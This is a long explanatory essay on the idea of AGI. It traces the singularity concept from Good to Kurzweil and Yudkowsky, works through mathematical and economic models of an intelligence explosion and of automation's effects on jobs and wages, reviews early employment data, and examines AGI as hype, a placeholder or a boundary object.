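If Chen and his colleagues are right, AGI has existed since at least February 2026, and life has gone on much as before. Many people would take that as proof that the machines cannot be AGI, because they expect AGI to bring the singularity, a point after which technology changes too fast or too strangely for anyone to predict. None of the eight definitions compared earlier mentions the pace of change. The expectation comes from an older argument about machines that design better machines, and several of the people who popularized "AGI" belonged to the circles that discussed that argument.

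### From Good to Kurzweil

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. An ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

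His argument starts from superintelligence, which is more than AGI requires. A machine that only matched a typical adult would be no better at designing AI than a typical adult.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known name, the singularity, at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. "Shortly after, the human era will be ended," he wrote. Vinge listed four routes: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users might do so together, people might merge with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. The last two could produce a singularity without AGI.

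The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the singularity's most famous advocate, brought the idea to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He relied less on Good's chain of machines than on the price of computing, which he expected to fall at an accelerating rate. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity around 2045, so he treated them as separate events about sixteen years apart.

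### Shared people, conferences and money

Eliezer Yudkowsky did the most to popularize "recursive self-improvement," the usual name for AI improving AI. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called MIRI. In a later paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, he starts from Good's paragraph and asks how fast a machine could become more intelligent by using its intelligence to improve itself. He also wrote a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 volume on AGI. Goertzel later became the institute's director of research.

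In 2006 the institute started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, with help from Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, who also funded the institute. Legg, who had proposed the name "AGI," and Hassabis spoke at the 2010 summit while they were starting DeepMind. Thiel's venture fund became one of DeepMind's first investors.

The leading AI companies later presented the two ideas together to the public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published a widely read series of essays in 2024 that included a chapter called *From AGI to Superintelligence*. A year later Sam Altman published an essay on the near future called *The Gentle Singularity*.

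AGI and the singularity never fully overlapped as ideas. Gubrud's 1997 paper was about an arms race, and Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent's intelligence but doesn't predict how quickly a better agent will follow. But someone who first heard of AGI at a Singularity Summit would naturally have thought they were the same idea.

### The TESCREAL account

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think this shared history explains why companies want AGI. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they group seven movements under one acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope that technology will transform human beings or spread intelligence through the universe. Rationalists try to reason better and have long worried about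 AI. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great weight to people in the far future.

Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted both eugenics and the word "transhumanism." They argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. They also argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety, and that researchers should instead build systems for defined tasks.

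Critics, including Ozy Brennan in the magazine Asterisk, replied that the acronym groups together people who disagree about almost everything that matters. Some people the label covers want to build AGI as fast as possible and others want governments to stop it, a difference that their shared intellectual origins do little to explain. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had earlier compared the account to a conspiracy theory and pointed to a left-wing tradition of thinking about future technology.

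Gebru and Torres are right that there was a social network, since the shared conferences and investors are well documented. It is much harder to show that today's engineers inherited eugenicists' attitudes through that network. Even proving that they did would not show that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics," also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which is valid regardless of his beliefs.

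An idea's history can still affect how much weight to give its supporters. If twenty people predict a singularity and all of them learned the idea from the same few books, their agreement is weaker evidence than twenty independent forecasts. The objection about safety testing, however, does not depend on where the idea of AGI came from.

### What has to be true for AGI to bring a singularity

AGI is a claim about ability, and the singularity is a claim about the pace of change. At least six premises are needed to get from one to the other:

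1. The machine can do AI research about as well as the people who do it now. A system could outperform people at most valuable work and still be a poor AI researcher.
2. It is cheap enough to run in very large numbers.
3. More research labor speeds up progress even if chips, data and experiments stay scarce.
4. New improvements do not become harder to find faster than the growing workforce can find them.
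5. The process continues until AI is far beyond human level, instead of stalling soon after it starts.
6. The new abilities change the world outside the laboratory at something like the same speed.

Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but he did not address most of this list. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote the word and respond that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find or if a scarce input limits the process.

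AGI may not even be necessary for an intelligence explosion, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. In his series Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that "we don't need to automate everything—just AI research." Cunningham and colleagues describe a related possibility, a "narrow" acceleration in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most economically useful work. That would be a kind of explosion, but people outside the industry might hardly notice it.

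### One equation, three futures

Most mathematical models of self-improving AI are built around a short equation:

dA/dt = cA^x

A is AI capability, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant c sets the initial speed. The exponent x determines how much faster AI improves as it becomes more capable. Doubling A doubles the rate of improvement if x is 1, less than doubles it if x is below 1, and more than doubles it if x is above 1.

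Suppose that A and c both equal 1 at the start, with time in years. The capability reached depends on x as follows:

| Time | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 1.1 | x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | 9.3 | No finite value |

When x is 1.5, the solution is A = 4/(2 − t)², where t is the number of years. The denominator reaches zero at two years, so A grows without limit as t approaches two. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. When x is 1.1, A also goes to infinity, but only after ten years. For the first two years its growth is hard to tell apart from ordinary exponential growth, so someone who saw only those years might not know whether a singularity was coming.

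People can use the equation without believing in infinite capability, and Ord doubts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that anyone in the field believes in it. Some limit would intervene before capability became infinite, but the curve could still describe a large part of the growth up to that point.

The exponent combines returns to research with AI's share in doing it. A simple version, adapted from the economic models that Ord reviews, is

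x = 1 − β + sλ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much extra labor helps, and s is AI's share of the research. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The formula holds the numbers of people and chips fixed and assumes that more AI labor can always make up for some of the missing human labor.

Suppose β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6. Then x is 0.5 if AI does none of the research, 0.8 if it does half, and 1.1 if it does all of it. Growth becomes faster than exponential only when AI does more than 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, of the research. If β were 0.7, x would be only 0.9 even if AI did all the research, and growth would stay slower than exponential.

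Calling a system AGI does not determine x. The label may give a rough idea of s, since a machine with human breadth could presumably do much of the research. But β and λ describe the research problems, so the same AGI could improve explosively in one world and gradually in another where good ideas ran out sooner.

The A in many recent models measures efficiency, meaning how much AI labor a fixed stock of chips can supply, which is not quite the same as intelligence. Ord points out that these models describe an efficiency explosion, in which the same chips run more and more copies of an equally clever system. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself cleverer.

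### The time it takes to go around the loop

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls this delay the generation time and proves that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. If every generation takes six months, capability rises about a thousandfold in five years but never becomes infinite. Now suppose the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and the total stays below 24 months however many generations we add, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. But the eighth generation would have to take less than three days, including training and testing.

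Chan, Winter and colleagues write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that training runs can now take three months or more. In the example, the fourth generation would already take half that time. Developers might shorten the delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this could go. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when nobody can shorten the generation time any further.

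The equation also leaves out limits on computing power. Automated researchers would need chips to run experiments as well as to run the AI itself, so a million of them sharing enough chips for a thousand would spend much of their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models whether research labor can replace experimental computing. If it can, more AI researchers would help even with a fixed supply of chips, but if the two work only in combination, the lack of chips would hold the researchers back. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings so far inconclusive.

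### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is clearly doing a growing share of the research. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, so they are not an independent measurement. In the same September post on the pace of AI development, the company reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

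These two findings are consistent. By the bottleneck arithmetic used earlier, even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, the remaining 74% would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.35 times, which is less than double.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI thinks the AI is worth paying for. But the figure measures an input to research, and a hundredfold increase in an input can produce a much smaller increase in output.

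Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that sustaining the acceleration would require each additional point to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

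To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. They spread that gain over the 16 points separating Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025, when any benefit was uncertain. The match is rough because the survey comes from Anthropic's report on a third model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

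On this estimate, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But they also think the return per point is increasing, so an average over the past two years may understate what the newest models contribute. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

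Chan and 21 coauthors put more emphasis on that possibility. The coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Chan and colleagues accept that current productivity gains have not reached the threshold but think newer systems are approaching it. They cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the returns to research in three areas of AI.

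These returns equal λ divided by β. They are not the same as the exponent x, although 1 is the tipping point for both once AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the returns stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates come from limited historical data, however, and nobody has fully automated AI research.

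Chan and colleagues also calculate that, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes how much such numbers would help, arguing in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more AI agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds little to their ability to solve harder ones.

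If breakthroughs require the second kind of ability, counting each copy as a researcher greatly overstates the size of the workforce. In an earlier post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

A later analysis, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that an intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of its simulations. It separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much useful work AI gets from each unit of computing on the tasks it already does. Writing better code at the same cost therefore counts as efficiency, which Tadepalli admits is unintuitive. Both must improve fast enough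 for an explosion to occur, and neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli found that capability is probably rising fast enough and that efficiency is close to the borderline.

That 49% is the share of simulations in which one model, with inputs drawn from uncertain estimates, produced a self-sustaining acceleration. It is not a measured probability of a singularity. Nearly half the uncertainty came from one input, the rate at which efficiency is improving, and AI companies have the best data on that rate.

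But more data may not bring agreement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a policy research center at Georgetown University, warns that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works and can interpret the same evidence in opposing ways. A direct experiment would be harder to explain away, and its result wouldn't depend on what people call AGI. Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the capabilities index. Anthropic could give similar research teams one model or the other and compare how much they achieve. If the teams with Opus 4.8 achieved at least 15% more, that model would have reached the estimated threshold.

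## How did AGI come to stand for job loss?

An intelligence explosion would require AI to replace people in only one occupation, AI research, but many people expect AGI to replace workers in most other occupations too. Simon's 1965 prediction and Gubrud's 1997 definition were both about work that people did. OpenAI's Charter strengthened this association with work in 2018 by making paid work the measure of AGI.

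### What the Charter builds in

On one reading, OpenAI's Charter makes the ability to replace workers part of what "AGI" means. It requires AGI to be "highly autonomous" and to outperform people at "most economically valuable work." The claim that AGI will do most paid work better than people is therefore true by definition, not a forecast. A brilliant machine that was no use to employers would not be AGI. The system must also be able to do the work on its own, so software that helps an accountant work twice as fast but still needs her would not qualify either.

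Employers would not necessarily replace them. An AI system might translate better than a translator but cost more. The Charter's definition also covers only "most" work, and the rest could employ many people. So even for someone who accepts that definition, "AGI will put most people out of work" is a prediction.

Other definitions are based on cognition. Chollet's is about how efficiently a system learns, and Google DeepMind's compares machines with people on cognitive tasks. Neither depends on whether anyone would pay for the results, so a system could meet either definition in a laboratory before any employer wanted it. A reader who knows only the Charter's definition may take an announcement of AGI in either of these senses as a threat to jobs.

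### From a task to a job

A machine that can do a task doesn't necessarily eliminate a job, partly because most jobs consist of many tasks. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) argues against the idea that AI will do to workers what tractors did to horses. It cites an estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. It also describes experiments in which AI cut the time for a writing task by 40% and helped programmers finish a task 56% faster. But the writers and programmers could spend the time they saved on other parts of their jobs.

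The AI must also be reliable. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 20-step task without an error only 82% of the time. That may be good enough for drafting advertisements but not for designing a bridge, where one mistake can cost far more than an engineer's salary.

Cost is another obstacle to automation. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to a paper on the economics of AGI, cites research by Svanberg and colleagues on tasks that computer vision could already do. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that employing people for these tasks would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

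Firms then have to adopt the technology. In September 2023, 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America, a research group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payroll records, cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which the share of American workers using AI approached half. The two figures are not directly comparable, because workers may use AI on their own initiative at firms that report no use. Both also count one small use of AI the same as a complete reorganization around it, so they are a poor guide to how many jobs are at risk.

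### Why the last task matters most

Even if AI lets firms make each unit with fewer workers, they may sell enough extra units to employ as many people as before. Suppose a job has ten equal tasks and AI takes over eight at no cost. Each unit now requires a fifth of the labor. If labor was the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on all the savings, the price also falls to a fifth of its old level.

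How much more people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If e is constant, they buy 5^e times as much. Since each unit requires a fifth of the labor, the demand for labor becomes

5^e × 1/5 = 5^(e − 1)

times its old level. For an industry that started with 100 workers, the results are:

| Tasks that AI does | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
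|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of ten | 45 workers | 100 workers | 224 workers |
| Nine of ten | 32 workers | 100 workers | 316 workers |
| All ten | 0 workers | 0 workers | 0 workers |

When e is 1.5, automating the ninth task creates 92 jobs, and automating the tenth eliminates all 316. A system that does eight or nine of the ten tasks does most of the work, so AI could come close to the Charter's standard in this industry while employment doubled or tripled. But the extra jobs depend on lower prices. If one company controlled the industry and didn't lower its price, it would sell no more than before and need only 20 workers.

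In practice, the elasticity of demand changes over time. Economic Forces describes research by the economist James Bessen on the textile industry, where power looms reduced the labor needed for each yard of cloth. Cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and employment rose for decades. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further automation reduced employment.

Programming may still be at the earlier stage. Economic Forces cites a US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that software developer employment will grow by 17.9% between 2024 and 2034, even though the occupation is directly exposed to AI. It acknowledges that the projection could be completely wrong. It also reports that workers receive 67% of the value added in the industries that buy the most software, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. The two groups of industries may differ in other ways,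 so the comparison does not show that automation raised the workers' share.

### If AI could do all valuable work

Economists who study AGI often assume complete automation because it removes the uncertainty about demand. If people still do two of the ten tasks, predicting employment requires knowing the elasticity of demand in each industry. If AI can do everything, the main question is what people could earn in competition with it. Complete automation is a stricter standard than the Charter's definition, which requires only "most" work.

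In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic on economics, defines AGI as knowing how to do all valuable work with computing power. This includes physical work, with computers controlling the machinery, and work that involves social interaction, such as therapy. He assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch.

People can still have jobs in Restrepo's model. The zeros in the table above come from assuming that AI is free, but AI in his model uses computing power, which is limited. Suppose that reproducing an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes $8 of computing. An employer would pay a bookkeeper up to $8 an hour, but no more, because each hour of the bookkeeper's work frees $8 of computing for other uses.

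Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. In this account, AI eventually performs all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human. Pay for that human work would still be limited, because firms would automate it if wages rose above the cost of the computing needed to replace the workers.

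Total income grows with the supply of computing, but wages do not keep up. Suppose all human work is worth as much as 100 units of computing. When the economy has 100 units of computing, workers earn half of all income. When it has 9,900 units, they earn 1%, although their wages have not fallen. As computing keeps expanding, labor's share approaches zero. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in Restrepo's AGI economy hardly anyone would notice. The title of his paper refers to this loss of importance.

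In this economy, output grows exponentially as long as computing does, even when AI does all the scientific research. Output never becomes infinite, as it would in a singularity. This result depends on Restrepo's assumption that the growth of computing is set outside the model, so AI cannot speed it up.

More surprisingly, Restrepo concludes that workers as a group earn more than they did before AGI. He imagines sending a small part of the workforce to a zone without AGI, where they could produce as much as they did before. If they were worth less than that in the new economy, moving them would increase total output. But a competitive economy already uses its workers as productively as possible, so they must be worth at least as much where they are.

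The argument has limits, some of which Restrepo acknowledges. The old economy in his proof has no computers, and Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain if the starting point were today's partly automated economy. The zone would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with everyone else for them. And total wages can rise while some people's wages collapse. If computing is plentiful and a worker's last remaining task is unautomated only because nobody knows how to automate it, the worker's pay falls suddenly when someone finds a way.

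### What happens if a few tasks remain human

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti do not assume that AI will ever do everything. They treat tasks as "weak links," meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant that gets its food for free can still serve only as many tables as its waiters can manage.

Jones and Tonetti find that even infinitely productive AI has modest effects if it does only some tasks, given their central assumption about how poorly tasks substitute for one another. They estimate that all the cognitive work a computer could do earns about a third of national income. Making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth, because everything else would still take as much effort as before.

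Their long-run results depend almost entirely on the last few tasks. If machines eventually do every task, the owners of machines receive all income, as in Restrepo's model. If 3% of tasks always require people, workers' share of income approaches 100%, because automated goods become so cheap that people spend nearly all their money on the few things that still need human work. In a case between these two, the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the owners of machines receive about 37% of income, roughly as they do now.

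When Jones and Tonetti base their simulation on the American private sector's past, these three futures look the same for 75 years, so nobody could tell early on which one was coming. Incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In another simulation, where machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. They also asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated in each period, which they describe as a "heroic measurement."

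Both models therefore imply that workers' share of income would vanish if machines did everything, but neither establishes whether any work will always need a person. Thompson and colleagues give professional sport as an example of such work, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay to watch. Economic Forces argues that richer people tend to spend more on services provided by people. It cites experiments in which exclusive ownership raised the value of human-made art by 44% and of AI-made art by only 21%.

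But people may not spend enough on such things. According to Economic Forces, the economist Philip Trammell expects AI to keep inventing new goods that compete for the same money. Coca-Cola's original drink once had half the American soda market, but its share fell below 20% as other drinks appeared, even though many people still liked it.

Economic Forces responds that if 15% of spending still goes to things with at least 30% human labor in them, workers receive at least 4.5% of all income (0.15 × 0.30). This shows that labor's share need not reach zero, but it assumes that the 15% survives, which Trammell doubts. Workers now receive about two thirds of income, so the economy would have to be about 15 times larger for a 4.5% share to match their total earnings today.

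### What has happened to jobs so far

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for early effects of AI on jobs in the records of the payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of American firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, and divided occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025.

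There was no similar gap for experienced workers. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job loss. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. The decline among young workers was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it for help with their own work. That pattern is the best reason to suspect AI as the cause, because a general slowdown in hiring would not obviously produce it.

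Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT was released, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used one of those national surveys and found no unusual rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 who had not gone on to further study. These graduates had an unemployment rate of 7.3% in the summer of 2026, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). Fairlie and Wu also found no significant change relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly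 two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure also showed no significant rise in 2026.

Both results can be right. A graduate who cannot find programming work and takes a warehouse job does not appear in the exposed occupations in ADP's records, but is not unemployed. AI may therefore be making some careers harder to enter without leaving more graduates out of work. Fairlie and Wu warn that later classes could be more affected if firms keep increasing their use of AI.

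Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says hiring of junior workers began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. He suspects firms are less willing to train beginners who work from home. That timing suggests something other than AI started the decline, but it does not explain why the gap kept growing through 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also still find the gap when they account for remote work.

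AI can also move work from one occupation to another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research on freelancers that found demand for skills such as writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) raises the concern that if AI does the tasks beginners used to learn from, firms may later lack experienced workers, whose jobs now look safe. Employment figures would not show this problem for years.

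### What executives have predicted

Some of the best-known predictions of job loss come from people who build or fund AI. Economic Forces quotes Musk as saying that AI will "replace all jobs" and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as calling AI "a general labor substitute." It also quotes OpenAI investors who speak of "80% of all jobs by 2030." By contrast, the combined forecast of the researchers surveyed in 2023 reached a 50% chance of full automation of labor only in 2116.

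These predictions differ in ways that matter for the models. Musk predicts complete automation, in which case labor's share of income falls to zero in both models. The investors' 80% leaves a fifth of jobs, and if people were still essential to that work, their wages could rise a great deal. Amodei's phrase resembles Restrepo's definition of AGI. If "substitute" means a machine that can do any job, people could still be employed if they worked for less than the machine costs.

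Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, as worrying that when the graduates of 2026 started work, "we could see the highest unemployment rate among them in years." Their figures for that summer do not support this, since the rate was higher in 2024. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, warned that young people would find fewer entry-level openings, which better fits the slower hiring in ADP's records.

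OpenAI has also written that the human role becomes "more important" as AI improves, and that a key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing. This is compatible with its Charter, because AI could outperform people at most valuable work without taking over that role. If only people could decide what is worth doing, that work would be one of Jones and Tonetti's weak links, and the people who did it might earn a large share of income. But a company might need only a few of them.

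## Is the term a placeholder for hopes and fears?

People expect AI to bring about things like mass unemployment and the singularity, but few definitions of AGI mention either. Some critics conclude that "AGI" is only a placeholder for such expectations, and that its meaning varies with what the speaker thinks AI will do to the world. On this view, an investor who hopes for profits means a machine that earns money, while a doctor who hopes for cures means one that does medical research.

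The important claim is that the meaning of "AGI" varies with people's hopes and fears. Strong feelings alone don't make a word a placeholder, since people also have them about cancer, and "cancer" is not one. The claim would gain support if speakers redefined AGI when their hopes or interests changed but the machines had not, or if nothing they could learn about a machine would persuade them that it was or wasn't AGI. It would lose support if people with opposite expectations had the same machine in mind, or if people with the same expectations defined AGI differently.

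The evidence is mixed. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly added a profit figure to their test for AGI in the year that Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, as the placeholder thesis would predict. But Kurzweil and Yudkowsky have much the same superhuman machines in mind, though Kurzweil looks forward to them and Yudkowsky expects them to kill everyone. A book review in Lawfare credits them and Vinge with a "loosely shared vision" in which humanity either turns galaxies into resources or becomes a resource itself. Legg and Hassabis share a goal, yet Hassabis's definition of AGI is more demanding. Some people also hold machines to a definition they have stated. ARC Prize, for example, declined to call Astra AGI after Astra scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's games.

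### What leaders hope for and fear

The heads of AI companies have described very large benefits from AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from 2024. In September, Altman wrote that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now." In October, Amodei imagined the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. On January 21, 2025, at President Trump's press conference about Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers, SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, announced "the beginning of our golden age," according to *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025). *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Hassabis said AGI could cure terrible diseases and find new sources of energy, after which people would "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy."

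Their fears are just as large. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), an essay for MIT Technology Review, reports that Musk has put the chance that AI annihilates humanity at 20%. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight on September 9, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

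Of these statements, only Hassabis's is about AGI. Son said that AGI was "not the goal" and that the artificial superintelligence to follow would solve mankind's problems. Amodei prefers the phrase "powerful AI" in his essay. The 2023 statement refers only to "AI," and Coxon wrote about "superintelligence." People would presumably have had the same hopes and fears if nobody had coined "AGI," which suggests that these hopes and fears are about very capable AI, whatever it is called.

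Altman's expectations of AGI have varied. In February 2025 he wrote that the price of many goods "will eventually fall dramatically." He has also said that AGI could arrive and "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way." Belsunces Gonçalves regards this ambiguity as "no accident," because it lets Altman play down the disruption while assuring investors of a return. But both statements could be true if AGI's effects arrive slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

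### Promises that attract money

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology affect the world before the technology exists. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a collection of such work. In Barkett's summary of this approach, a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come true. Harro van Lente, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier described how promises also create obligations. Once investors and competitors accept a promise, the people who made it have to work toward it, and the competitors feel they must keep up.

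OpenAI's fundraising follows this pattern. In April 2025 the company raised up to $40 billion in a round led by SoftBank, with AGI research as a stated purpose. The money pays for the chips and researchers OpenAI needs to build what it promised. In September OpenAI and Nvidia announced a partnership to supply at least ten gigawatts of computing. Altman claimed on CNBC that without such building, people would have to choose between a cure for cancer and free education. The predicted date of AGI also matters for hiring. A senior AI executive told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because companies could not recruit from the trading firm Jane Street if it were further off, and there would be little point in joining if it were almost here.

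Warnings about AGI can also attract money. Yudkowsky, who fears AGI, is credited with introducing Thiel to DeepMind's founders before Thiel invested. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the same complaint about people who warn of existential risk in general.

Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a case of "deep hype," meaning promises so large and so distant that nobody can check them now. Vagueness helps such promises last, because a company that promises AGI can change the product or the date, while a company that promises a new kind of insulin has failed if the insulin doesn't work. The description fits Hassabis's remark about the galaxy, but it fits Legg less well, because in 2011 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, which is now close.

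The sociology of expectations explains how a promise gathers support, but it does not show whether the promise is false. Technologies that succeeded, such as railways, needed promises too. Brown and Michael (2003) note in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most before a product has shown its practical value. That describes OpenAI in 2019 better than OpenAI at the end of 2025, when its annualized revenue exceeded $20 billion and investors could consider sales as well as promises.

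### One word for people who want different things

People can cooperate on something they each understand differently. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer called such a thing a boundary object in a 1989 study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley. According to *Boundary Objects*, the museum's director wanted to advance the theory of evolution, while the amateurs who supplied his specimens cared about conservation or hoped to make money. A dead squirrel could therefore be evidence to the director and income to a trapper.

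"AGI" had a similar role in OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit everyone. A researcher could see AGI as a scientific problem, an investor could see it as a product, and someone who feared it could see it as a hazard that careful people should handle first. All of them could support the mission. Unlike a placeholder, a boundary object can have a quite definite meaning for each group.

Star and Griesemer thought the museum also needed standards. If collectors follow the same rules for preserving and labeling animals, a scientist can use a specimen from a trapper who has no interest in evolution. OpenAI and Microsoft shared the word "AGI" but had no equally clear rules for applying it, which became a problem once billions of dollars depended on whether AGI had arrived.

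The political theorist Ernesto Laclau had a different explanation of how a word can unite people. His "empty signifier" is a word that stands for many unmet demands at once and so loses its particular meaning. "Order" is one of his examples. When a society is collapsing, one person wants food and another wants safe streets, but both can call for order, and politicians compete to present their own program as the way to restore it.

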